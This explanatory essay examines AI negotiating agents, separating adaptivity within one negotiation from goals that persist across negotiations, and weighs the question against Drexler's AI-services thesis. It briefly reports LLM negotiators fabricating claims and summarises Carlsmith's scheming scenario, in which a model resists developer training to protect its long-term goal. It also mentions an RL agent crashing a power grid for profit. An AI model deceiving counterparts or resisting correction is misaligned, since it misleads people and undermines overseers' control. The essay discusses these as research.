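# Adaptivity within a negotiation and persistent goals across negotiations in AI agents

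## What a negotiating agent does, and why it tests the case for AI services

In a negotiation, parties who could all gain from an agreement but want different terms trade proposals until they settle or walk away. A negotiating agent is a program that does this on someone's behalf. Researchers have built such programs for decades, mostly to exchange numbers under fixed rules. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, widened the field because an agent that reads and writes ordinary language can bargain over nearly anything, and can argue, flatter or bluff as it does.

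In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had AI agents trade goods on behalf of its own staff. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy or sell, and at what prices. Their answers became the instructions for 69 Claude agents, one per employee, each with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a chat channel without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods in person.

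An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it negotiates for. For each negotiation, the principal gives the agent a *mandate*, which consists of the objective, the limits and the authority to sign. In Project Deal, the mandate came from the interview and agents had full authority to sign, which is not how Anthropic thinks companies should deploy agents in the real world.

Some parts of a mandate mattered much more than others. Certain employees wanted their agents to drive a hard bargain, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Items from the aggressive sellers sold for roughly $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and once the researchers accounted for that, the aggressive manner had no statistically significant effect. The strength of the model did have a significant effect. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, then the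 company's best model, sold a broken folding bike for $65, but when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented the same seller to the same buyer, the bike sold for $38. The participants were volunteers trading with coworkers, so the experiment is better evidence that delegation works than of how agents fare against a determined adversary.

### A sale with 20 to divide

Most research on the subject uses a simpler setting than an office flea market, often one small sale to which nearly all the vocabulary of bargaining applies. In the version that Liu, Wang and colleagues used at Google Research in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a seller has an item that cost 43 to produce and a buyer has a budget of 63. Each knows only their own figure. They alternate for at most ten turns. On each turn, a party makes a formal move, such as proposing or accepting a price,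 and can attach a free-text message. The sale ends when a party accepts, when a party rejects outright, or when the turns run out.

This is *alternating-offers bargaining with a deadline*. The seller's 43 and the buyer's 63 are their *reservation values*, the worst prices each would accept rather than have no deal. The *surplus* is the total gain the two can divide if they make a deal, here 63 − 43 = 20. Each party's *payoff* is its share of that gain, which is the price minus 43 for the seller and 63 minus the price for the buyer. Both payoffs are zero if they fail to agree.

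| Outcome | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at 41 | −2 | 22 | 20 |
| Deal at 45 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Deal at 53 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Deal at 60 | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the same for every deal because the price divides the surplus without changing its size, as *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) explains for a similar game. Papers often report the result as each side's share of the surplus. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the buyer's share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*), where *b* and *s* are the two reservation values and *p* is the price. A deal at 50 gives the seller 35% and the buyer 65%. The deal in the first row is a mistake by the seller, since walking away would have been worth more, and avoiding such deals is the least that a principal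 can ask of an agent.

An earlier version of the sale used 40 and 60 as the two figures. Liu and colleagues changed them because they found that numbers that are not multiples of five make the problem harder for the models. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) used the old figures and found that most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50, to the buyer's advantage. GPT-4, one of the strongest models of that period, bought at an average price of 41, which left its sellers with about 1 of the 20 available to divide.

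The surplus stays fixed only if delay does not reduce it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer who knows the likely demand for a product bargains with a supplier who does not, and delay shrinks the value of any contract they reach. The LLM agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and, leaving delay aside, captured 95.4% of the best possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and lost between 21% and 34% of that surplus to the extra rounds, depending on how patient the parties were.

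A principal can freely instruct its agent to act more or less patient than the principal's actual cost of delay would justify. In the same experiments, this setting accounted for 90% of the explained variance in how the two sides divided the surplus, more than anything else Liang and Xu varied, and the best value differed by role and by model. So a principal in a hurry may do better with a mandate that tells its agent to act patient, even though that misrepresents the principal's situation.

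In the 43/63 sale, neither side loses anything by waiting until the turns run out, at which point both get zero. An offer made on turn ten can't be accepted because no turns are left. The last offer that counts therefore comes on turn nine, from whoever opened, and the other party can only accept it or get zero. Liu and colleagues treat going second as the worse position in this game. A buyer who cared only about this payoff would accept a final offer of 62, since that leaves a payoff of 1 instead of zero.

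The seller could exploit this fully if the seller knew that the buyer's budget was 63, but the seller does not. Suppose the seller opens at 60 and the buyer offers 46. The seller comes down to 57, and the buyer goes up to 48. The seller tries 54, and the buyer offers 50 and says this is really the limit. The buyer may be telling the truth, in which case pressing for 54 will kill a deal worth 7 to the seller. Or the buyer may be bluffing and able to pay 13 more. The offers so far are consistent with both possibilities. A seller who demands too much risks the no-deal outcome in the table, and one who believes the buyer too easily gives the surplus away. Before the first offers, neither side can even be sure that any price suits them both, since for all the seller knows, the buyer's budget is 40.

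An *episode* is one complete negotiation, from the first offer to a deal or a breakdown, with its own payoff. Liu and colleagues have the same two agents play the sale many times, and each episode ends with its own reward before the next begins. People who bargain often meet again, so a real seller may care about the next sale while making this one. Whether an agent should do so too is a separate question from how well it handles the current buyer.

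### The services thesis

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposes a model of advanced AI that leaves little room for agents with purposes of their own. Drexler starts from the observation that people want AI for what it can do, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem: "AI systems deliver value by delivering services." In his model, *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), general capability comes from many systems that each perform a bounded task, and developing new services is itself one of the services. The rival model is the artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. Contributors to the forum LessWrong similarly describe a service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, and an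 AGI agent as pursuing open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Drexler argues that if services can together supply everything such an agent could, nobody has a compelling practical reason to build the agent, which would be harder to make and more dangerous to have. Stable agents that carry out set tasks still count as services in his model. He expects competition to push fast, tactical decisions over to AI while people keep the strategic ones, where speed matters less and they can weigh the AI's advice before choosing.

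### Why bargaining looks like a counterexample

Drexler's standard illustration is language translation. The system takes in text and produces text, and its job ends when the translation is done, however much knowledge of the world it needs. It also helps that the source text does not change in response to the system's work.

Within the range of possible prices, whatever the seller gains the buyer loses, so a buyer who can pay up to 63 has every reason to make that limit look like 52. Suppose the seller's lowest acceptable price is 43 and its agent follows a script: open at 60, come down by 3 each time, and never go below 45. Its five offers are 60, 57, 54, 51 and 48. A buyer who spots the pattern can make polite low offers until turn nine and then accept 48, for a payoff of 15 against the seller's 5. The script also fails against a buyer whose true budget is 46, because it never gets low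 enough in time, and a deal that would have created a surplus of 3 falls through. A better step size would not fix this, because the right concession depends on the buyer, and the seller can learn what it needs to know about the buyer, if at all, only from how the buyer behaves.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a single episode of their sale, no one policy does as well as possible against every opponent. For any policy fixed in advance, there is some opponent against whom it earns at most the best achievable payoff divided by the number of different messages the negotiator could have sent. An example is an opponent who gives way only on hearing one particular sentence. Nobody bargains like that, so we can learn little about real buyers from the size of the bound. But the milder point, that no one policy is best against every opponent, does show up in practice. Liu and colleagues gave agents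 seven different sets of instructions, including "cunning", "desperate", "fully rational" and tit-for-tat, and matched them against each other. None of the seven came out best against all the others.

A *policy* in the theorem takes the whole conversation so far as its input, so it can answer a stubborn buyer differently from an eager one. The result therefore covers negotiators that adapt during a conversation as well as those that follow a fixed script. It rules out a single policy that is ideal against every counterpart. But it concerns only the payoff of one episode, so it leaves open whether good bargaining requires an agent with goals that persist after the deal is done.

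Signals are even harder to read when there are more parties. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), one seller talks to several buyers at once through separate sealed channels, with a limited number of messages. The seller has to find out which buyer has the highest hidden budget, but each message it uses to probe one buyer leaves one fewer for closing a deal with another. It must also keep every price at or above its own cost. It seems unlikely that anyone could write down the right sequence of offers beforehand.

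Negotiation is an awkward case for the services thesis because it seems to call for guile and some foresight, which people associate with someone who has interests to defend. A critic can say that a bounded service will lose to an agent with goals of its own, and that principals who notice this will buy the agent instead. If that is right, Drexler's claim that the incentives for such agents are weak fails in a trade where the incentives are measured in money.

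But "flexible" covers two things here. A seller's agent may change its offers in response to what this buyer does, such as holding at 57 because the buyer has moved after every refusal so far. That is flexibility within the episode, and the agent's objective need only cover the 20 at stake in this deal. Or the agent may sell the item for 47, when it could have had 55, because it wants this buyer to come back next month. It gives up 8 now for something outside the present episode because its objective extends beyond the deal. An agent could have either trait without the other. For example, it might be a shrewd haggler with no objective beyond the current sale.

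Adaptivity within a negotiation and persistent goals across negotiations both look like the opposite of following a script, which is probably why arguments about AI negotiators tend to confuse them. Separating them raises two questions. The first is which one increases the payoff, and by how much. The second is whether the case for AI services, or the critic's case against it, depends on confusing the two.

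## Adapting to the other side within one negotiation

The scripted seller who came down by 3 each turn, whatever the buyer did, lacked *within-negotiation adaptivity*, or flexibility within the episode. Most negotiating programs that have it share a design. In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues took 21 agents from the 2010 to 2012 rounds of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) and found they could rebuild most of them from three interchangeable parts. The *bidding strategy* sets how much to ask for at each point. The *opponent model* estimates the other side's preferences, limits or next moves from its behaviour. The *acceptance rule* determines whether to take the current offer.

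When an offer arrives, the agent adds it to the record and updates the opponent model. The bidding strategy then sets a target payoff and lists the offers that would yield about that much. From that list, the agent picks the offer that the opponent model predicts the other side will like best. The agent applies its acceptance rule last. A popular rule is to accept any offer better than the one the agent was about to propose, which requires having a proposal ready.

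Baarslag and colleagues point out that an agent may predict the other side's preferences very well and still earn little because it concedes far too quickly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that modelling a partner and carrying out a strategy over many turns are also distinct abilities in LLMs that negotiate over several attributes in ordinary language. An LLM agent usually has no separate parts to inspect, since it models the opponent and chooses its moves in the same stretch of generated text. Liu and colleagues add some structure with a prompt that makes the model list five strategies on every turn, choose the most promising one given its past dealings with this opponent, justify the choice, and only then write its message.

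### Estimating what the other side wants

When the parties negotiate only about price, each side already knows what the other prefers, and the unknown is how far the other will go. Preferences become a puzzle once there are several things to settle. Suppose that a supplier and an office manager have fixed the price of some laptops and still have to agree on delivery (one, two or four weeks) and warranty (one, two or three years). The usual assumption is that the manager values a package as a weighted sum:

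*u* = *w*(delivery) × *e*(delivery) + *w*(warranty) × *e*(warranty)

The weights *w* add up to 1 and measure how much each issue matters. Each *e* is a score between 0 and 1 for the delivery time or warranty in the package. The supplier knows none of these numbers and can only infer them from the manager's offers.

A *frequency model* counts. Its premises are that people keep asking for the things they want most, and that they vary the things they care less about. Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, set out a simple version known as Smith's model. For each issue, let *C*⁺ be the count of the value that the other side has offered most often, and *C*ˢᵘᵐ the total count of offers. The estimated weight of the issue is *C*⁺/*C*ˢᵘᵐ, and the estimated score of a value *v* is *C*ᵥ/*C*⁺. The model then divides the weighted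 sum by the total of the weights, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Say the manager has made ten offers:

| Value | Offers containing it | Estimated score | Estimated weight of the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery in one week | 8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Delivery in two weeks | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Delivery in four weeks | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Three-year warranty | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two-year warranty | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
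| One-year warranty | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the supplier would earn the same from one-week delivery with a one-year warranty as from two-week delivery with a three-year warranty, the model can break the tie. It gives the fast package (0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4)/1.3 = 0.77 and the slow one (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1)/1.3 = 0.54, so the supplier should propose fast delivery. Multiplying a weight by a score cancels *C*⁺ and leaves the share of offers that contained the value, so the model ranks packages by how often the manager has asked for their contents.

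That keeps the computation light enough for very large sets of possible deals, but it also makes the model prone to error. If a manager sends the same opening demand ten times in a row, both issues get a weight of 1, which doesn't show which matters more. Four-week delivery gets a score of 0 if the manager has never proposed it, even if they would happily accept it. The model also ignores the reasons behind an offer, so the count for two-week delivery goes up even if the manager moved to it only because the supplier had been pushing for it. And if a long warranty is worth having only when the laptops arrive late and untested, the weighted sum can't express the manager's preferences, whatever the counts.

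A *Bayesian model* starts from a list of hypotheses about the other side and shifts belief among them as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of hypothesis *H* after evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / Σⱼ P(*E* | *H*ⱼ) × P(*H*ⱼ)

P(*H*) is the belief before the evidence, P(*E* | *H*) is how likely the evidence would be if *H* were true, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses. P(*E* | *H*) is hard to estimate because an offer doesn't show how much it is worth to the person making it. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey of the field by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), describes the best-known solution, by Hindriks and Tykhonov. In this solution, the agent assumes that its opponent starts by demanding a lot and concedes over time. It can then check whether, under each hypothesis, the latest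 offer is worth about as much to the opponent as it should be at this stage.

Suppose a supplier starts with two equally likely hypotheses about a manager. In one, the manager puts 0.7 of the weight on delivery and 0.3 on warranty, and in the other the weights are reversed. The manager asks for one-week delivery (score 1) and a two-year warranty (score 0.5, say). This package is worth 0.85 to a manager who cares more about delivery and 0.65 to one who cares more about warranty. If the supplier expects the manager to hold out for about 0.9 at this point, the delivery hypothesis fits better. With a bell curve of standard deviation 0.2 around the expected value, the two likelihoods are in the ratio 0.97 to 0.46, and the probability of the delivery hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.68. Another offer like it, at the same expected level, would raise it to 0.82.

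But suppose the manager is in a hurry and has already come down to 0.65. If the supplier had assumed this, the same offer would have matched the warranty hypothesis exactly, and belief in the delivery hypothesis would have fallen to 0.38. The conclusion depends on a guess about how fast the other side concedes. Hindriks and Tykhonov reduce this problem by also spreading belief over several concession patterns.

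The list of hypotheses also grows quickly. Five issues can be ranked in 120 orders, and if each issue has only three candidate shapes for its scores, there are 243 combinations of shapes. The agent would then have to update 29,160 hypotheses after every offer. Hindriks and Tykhonov proposed a variant that learns the weights and the scores separately, but it requires one more assumption.

The same rule can estimate the other side's limit. Zeng and Sycara introduced a method for this in the 1990s, which Baarslag and colleagues describe as the oldest and most popular. The hypotheses are possible reservation values. The agent takes their starting probabilities from previous negotiations and updates them, assuming that early offers are likely to be far from the limit. An agent may also estimate the other side's deadline and stall if its own deadline is later.

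### Following a formula, imitating, and switching

The simplest bidding strategies ignore the other side completely. Baarslag and colleagues give the standard *time-dependent* formula, in which *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline:

target(*t*) = *P*min + (*P*max − *P*min) × (1 − *F*(*t*)), where *F*(*t*) = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *t*^(1/*e*)

*P*max and *P*min set the range of the agent's demands, *k* fixes the opening offer and *e* sets the shape of the concession. For a seller who wants to go from 60 down to 45, with *k* = 0, the formula gives these prices:

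| Time elapsed | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Half | 59.5 | 52.5 | 46.9 |
| 90% | 51.1 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| All | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Researchers call the slow-to-concede curve on the left *Boulware*, after a General Electric executive known for making unions offers he wouldn't improve, and the curve on the right *Conceder*. The seller has to choose *e* before the buyer has done anything. A buyer who suspects the formula can also fit a curve to the offers so far and estimate the seller's floor of 45 well before the offers reach it.

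*Tit-for-tat* tactics do respond. In the relative version, the seller copies the buyer's last concession in percentage terms:

next price = own last price × (buyer's previous offer / buyer's latest offer)

If the buyer goes from 46 to 48 while a tit-for-tat seller stands at 57, the seller's next price is 57 × 46/48 = 54.6. If the buyer stays at 48, the ratio is 1 and the seller doesn't move. Other versions copy the amount of the concession, or average over several turns. This protects the seller from conceding without getting anything in return, but it doesn't estimate why the buyer is moving slowly. A buyer with a budget of 50 has little room and will make tiny concessions near the end, and so will a buyer with a budget of 63 who is bluffing. Tit-for-tat treats them identically, and may lose a deal with the poorer buyer that both sides wanted. If two tit-for-tat agents both stop conceding,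 neither will move again before the deadline.

An agent can do better by identifying what kind of opponent it faces and choosing a strategy to suit. In *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies*, Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai (2021) trained separate bidding strategies against a few standard opponents. They also trained a classifier that uses the opponent's latest 20 offers to estimate, after every round, the probability of each standard type. The agent can then switch mid-session to the strategy it learned against the most likely type.

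Sengupta and colleagues began with one standard opponent, which bid at random, and then added a Boulware agent and a tit-for-tat agent. They also considered seven strong ANAC finishers, but would add one as a new type only if a strategy trained specifically against it scored at least 10% better than their existing agent did. None of the seven met this threshold. They take this to mean that even a sophisticated bidder behaves like one of the three simple types during any given stretch of a negotiation. Their agent also outscored all seven finishers.

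Classifying an opponent is difficult because the opponent reacts to the agent doing the classifying. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise which of ten known strategies an opponent was using, eight of them from ANAC finalists. They kept their own agent on a single tit-for-tat strategy while collecting the examples, and they note that an agent with several strategies would need a separate set of examples for each. They also assumed that the opponent keeps one strategy throughout. An agent that switches strategy after recognising its opponent therefore leaves the conditions its classifier was trained under. It can gather new evidence after the switch, but a short negotiation may not leave enough time.

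Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2022), in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, divide the session into phases and let the agent learn, without labelling opponents, how long each phase should last and which tactic to use in it. One acceptance tactic compares the latest offer with the best offers received so far, so the agent automatically demands more from a generous opponent. The agent can lower its acceptance threshold as time passes.

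"Adaptive" can also describe agents that hardly change strategy during a negotiation. *ChargingBoul*, an ANAC agent (Shymanski, 2025), classifies opponents as Boulware, Hardliner or Conceder and adjusts its concessions accordingly, but it bases the classification on offers from the previous session. Shymanski lists changing strategy in real time within a session as future work.

### "53 is my limit"

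Negotiating programs may exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, while people may exchange as few as ten. The 43/63 sale allows at most ten turns, so a frequency model would have very little data. People make up for having few offers by talking, and LLM agents can do the same, but what they say may be false. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented claims about their alternatives to a deal. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), one side stood to gain from a price but publicly claimed the opposite, and the buyer later used the false claim in its explanation.

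A seller has to decide what to do with a buyer's claim that might be false. Suppose the seller's cost is 43 and the buyer's budget is either 63 or 53, with equal probability. The seller can make one final take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the buyer will accept any price at least 1 below their budget. The only prices worth considering are 62 and 52. At 62, the seller earns 19 if the budget is 63 and nothing if it is 53, because the buyer walks away. At 52, the seller earns 9 either way. Before the buyer says anything, the seller should ask 62, which earns 0.5 × 19 = 9.5 on average, slightly more than 9.

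Now the buyer says, "53 is my limit." Suppose that a buyer with a budget of 53 says this with probability 0.9, and a buyer with 63 says it, as a bluff, with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the seller's belief that the budget is 53 becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

A price of 62 is now worth 0.4 × 19 = 7.6 to the seller, while a price of 52 is still worth 9, so the seller should come down. The seller hasn't caught anyone lying and doesn't especially trust the statement, since 40% of the buyers who make it are bluffing. A modest shift in belief was enough because the two prices were worth nearly the same to begin with. The seller would have learned more if the buyer had not claimed a limit of 53, because such a buyer has a budget of 63 with probability 0.8, which makes a price of 62 worth 15.2.

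This result depends on 63-buyers bluffing 60% of the time. If they bluff 90% of the time, as often as 53-buyers tell the truth, the calculation becomes 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. The statement then carries no information, so the belief doesn't change and the best price is 62 again. A lower price is no longer better once 63-buyers bluff more than 81% of the time.

Buyers have an incentive to bluff more often. A 63-buyer who gets the price down to 52 by claiming a limit of 53 gains 11 instead of 1, and making the claim doesn't reduce that gain. If all buyers cared only about money and knew how the seller reasons, every 63-buyer would make this claim and sellers would ignore it. The claim is informative only if some 63-buyers refrain from making it, for example because they dislike lying. With LLM buyers, the reason would have to be a habit left by training or an instruction from the principal, and a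 seller's agent would have to know how common each is. *Used Car Salesbots?* gives its agents some of the information needed to interpret such claims, by telling each of them either the other's reservation price or a range containing it, depending on the condition. A prompt can supply the bluffing rate only if somebody has measured it.

### Making bluffs unprofitable instead of spotting them

Poker programs deal with liars differently. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and an opponent bets another 100, possibly with a worthless hand. If the player calls exactly half the time, a pure bluff gains nothing on average, because the bluffer wins 100 chips half the time and loses 100 the other half. The player doesn't need to guess whether this opponent is honest. In a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, a complete strategy built on this principle, called an *equilibrium* strategy,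 can't lose on average against any opponent, as long as the players take turns in each position.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus on this idea. In January 2017 it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It had computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of the game by playing against itself, and it calculated a more detailed strategy for the current situation during each hand. It did not try to learn whether a particular professional bluffed too much or folded too easily.

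The professionals looked for weaknesses in Libratus, especially by betting unusual amounts that its simplified version of the game handled crudely. Each night, the program identified the bet sizes that they had used most and that its strategy covered poorly, and computed better responses to them. Its opponents' bets therefore determined which parts of its strategy it repaired, but the repairs were approximate equilibrium strategies, meant to be sound against any player, and didn't target the four professionals' habits.

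Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed with Facebook's AI laboratory, beat professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019. It too learned by self-play, and it didn't adapt to the tendencies of the people it faced. When it looked ahead during a hand, it considered that each opponent might continue with Pluribus's own precomputed strategy or with one of three versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. This kept it from choosing a plan that worked only if the others played as expected. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

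The seller has an equivalent of calling half the time, which is to ask 62 and ignore what the buyer says. The average payoff per sale depends on how often 63-buyers really bluff:

| Seller's rule | Bluff 60% of the time | Bluff 90% of the time | Always bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 52 after "53 is my limit", otherwise 62 | 10.55 | 9.05 | 8.55 |
| Always ask 62 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Always ask 52 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

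Listening gains 1.05 when the seller is right about the buyers and loses 0.95 when all the buyers have learned to exploit it. Asking 62 regardless is safe against any amount of lying but would do badly if most budgets were 53. Only the strategy in the bottom row is safe against both lying and low budgets. Baarslag and colleagues lean towards listening because, as in poker, exploiting a weak opponent may work better than playing the theoretically best strategy. That seems right when the buyers are ordinary people, but wrong when they are programs that can try the same sentence on a seller ten thousand times.

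A purely defensive approach also works better in poker than in negotiation, because chips that one player loses go to the others. When a seller refuses to believe a buyer who really has only 53, neither side gets the surplus of 10. A negotiator who ignores everything the other side says can't be fooled, but will miss deals that a better-informed one would make.

Every number in that table concerns the sale in progress. Learning the 0.6 from hundreds of earlier buyers would improve the seller's estimate, but its objective would still be the price minus 43. Libratus carried its repairs from one day to the next, but both players started every hand with the same number of chips, and it played each hand only for the chips in that hand. Sengupta and colleagues explicitly restrict their setting so that one session cannot influence what any negotiator does in later ones. The reward in their training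 was the agent's payoff from the deal, or −1 if there was none. Since a breakdown really paid 0, this made the agent somewhat more willing to settle the current deal than its payoff justified.

A goal that persists across negotiations would add a term to these sums for the payoff from later sales, which no method described here counts. Before the buyer speaks, asking 52 instead of 62 costs the seller 0.5 on average, and only that payoff could make up for the loss.

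## Persistent goals, and what is mistaken for them

To state exactly how later sales can enter an agent's objective, let *u*ₖ be the payoff from episode *k* in a series of negotiations, and let δ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant payoffs count for less. In each episode, an agent with an *episode-bounded objective* makes whatever offers maximise the expected value of

*u*ₖ

and then starts afresh on the next. An agent with a *persistent goal* makes the offers that maximise the expected value of

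*u*ₖ + δ*u*ₖ₊₁ + δ²*u*ₖ₊₂ + …

The terms after *u*ₖ add up to the discounted *continuation value*, which is how much the situation at the end of this episode is worth in later ones. That situation includes whether the buyer is still a customer, what the buyer has learned about the seller, and what price they both now consider normal. If δ is 0, these terms vanish and the persistent goal becomes the episode-bounded one.

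The seller with a cost of 43 could get 55 but is considering 47. For simplicity, this example assumes that the buyer comes back next month only after paying 47, that the second sale would earn 10, and that there are no later sales.

| | Sell at 55 | Sell at 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from this sale | 12 | 4 |
| Payoff from the next sale | 0 | 10 |
| Total for an episode-bounded seller | 12 | 4 |
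| Total with δ = 0.9 | 12 | 13 |
| Total with δ = 0.7 | 12 | 11 |

So a seller with a persistent goal concedes only if it is patient enough, which here means a δ above 0.8. The same goal can also make a seller less willing to concede. If the buyer offers 45 on turn nine, an episode-bounded seller accepts, because a gain of 2 is better than none. A seller who expects three more sales to this buyer may refuse, because a buyer who has seen it give in will wait for it to do so again. With δ = 0.9, refusing is worthwhile if it raises the price by 1 in each of the three later sales.

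The two objectives lead to different offers only when the current negotiation affects later ones. An agent that sells a hundred unrelated items to a hundred strangers who never meet would make the same offers under either objective, because the price it charges one stranger doesn't change what the next will pay. Nobody could tell from its record, however long, which objective it had.

### Less now for more later

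A test for persistent goals has to link separate negotiations. The tester offers the agent a worse deal now that leads to a better one later, gives it no instruction that rewards the later deal, and sees whether it accepts.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a very small version of this test for learning programs. The program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present move and its previous one. The researchers set its discount factor to 0, so it was supposed to maximize only the present round's reward.

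| Move in the previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains a program 0.5 at once and loses it 1 in the following round. A program that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Plain learning algorithms almost always learned to defect, as a discount factor of 0 implies. But when the researchers trained a large population of programs side by side and kept replacing the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth, many of the programs learned to cooperate, even though their discount factor was still 0.

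Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, sometimes produced cooperation without any such selection. In three of five runs, the program cooperated in 80–90% of rounds because it misattributed rewards. It mostly repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves tended to follow other cooperative moves, when rewards were higher anyway, and it credited the current move with a reward that the previous one had earned. The program accepts less now and gets more later, but it does not look ahead.

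One concession is therefore weak evidence of a persistent goal, and the tester should also vary whether the buyer will return. A seller that accepts 47 because it expects the buyer back should hold out for 55 when it learns that the buyer is about to emigrate. A seller that still accepts 47 has a habit of conceding, which only further training or a new instruction would change.

The test can also miss a persistent goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, imagines a model that has come to want gold coins over all time, although its developers rewarded it only for coins collected within a short window. The developers could offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more later and train it against accepting. Carlsmith thinks this may work on a model that doesn't yet understand that it is in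 training. A model that does understand may refuse the trade because it has a long-term goal and doesn't want its developers to alter it. Refusing the trade is therefore stronger evidence that a program lacks a long-term goal when the program is simple than when it is sophisticated.

A test may not be able to settle whether an agent is goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On that view, a test shows which description best predicts an agent's choices, not what is happening inside the agent. For a principal, the prediction is most of what matters, because if an agent reliably gives up 8 today in exchange for next month's business, the principal loses 8 today under any theory of goals.

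### Notes, training and reputation

Several other things carry over from one negotiation to the next and can make an agent appear to have a persistent goal. One is *cross-episode memory*. For example, an office's purchasing agent might have notes showing that a supplier held its price until the final day last spring, then cut it by a tenth. The agent therefore waits for the final day this spring. Its behaviour depends on the earlier negotiation, but its only aim is still to buy this year's paper cheaply.

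The case changes if the agent accepts a worse deal to get information for its notes. It might open with an absurdly low offer, expecting to lose this year's order, because the supplier's reaction will show how low it can go next year. Unless the principal asked for this experiment, the agent has a persistent goal, because it is sacrificing part of one negotiation's payoff to improve another's. The notes alone don't show whether an agent has such a goal.

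Training on thousands of past deals is easier to confuse with a goal, since people tend to acquire skill and ambition together. Drexler separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for how well it learns and an expert intelligent for what the expert can do. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system, freezing it and releasing it as fixed software. A frozen negotiator may have learned all its skill from a million past sales and still place no value on future ones.

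*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a clear example, in which a program learns to play a game called Craftax in episodes of at most 4,096 steps. Each episode has one goal, and the program earns a reward of 1 only at the step where it reaches that goal. The game then resets the program's location, health and inventory. Only what the program has learned carries over to the next episode, so it cannot save up anything in the game for later.

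People also learn mostly from their own experience, while a company can pool the experience of all its machines. In Drexler's example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars gathers experience from the whole fleet, trains centrally and sends every car the upgrade. With *N* cars, experience accumulates *N* times as fast, and each car bears 1/*N* of the training cost. Purchasing agents could work the same way, with a thousand copies each handling one supplier a day. What one copy learned from a bad deal would then improve the next version of every copy.

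Pooling can produce deals that look like investments. Drexler notes that pooled data may include actions that help the training but lower the reward of the copy that took them. For example, a purchasing agent in training might make an offer that its current strategy rates as poor, so that the developer can see how suppliers respond. The offer is an investment by the developer's training system, and the copy that loses the order need not have any interest in the outcome.

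*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by giving higher rewards for better results. Drexler argues that this need not make the agent seek as many rewards as possible, because rewards are signals that a training system uses to adjust the agent, and the finished agent works without receiving any. A persistent goal would also require adding up rewards across episodes, which generally isn't possible. Researchers who trained one agent on many Atari games found that they could not scale the scores and sum them as if they all measured the same kind of value.

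But this only shows that a trained negotiator need not have a persistent goal. Drexler allows that designers can merge the levels he separates. His example is a reinforcement learning system with internet access and the objective of maximising the money that flows into certain accounts, which might crash a power grid to profit from a bet on falling prices. Carlsmith adds that a goal can extend further into the future than the rewards that shaped it. Evolution has not selected anyone for effects a trillion years from now, but some people care about them anyway. How often training produces persistent goals is a separate question from what counts as one.

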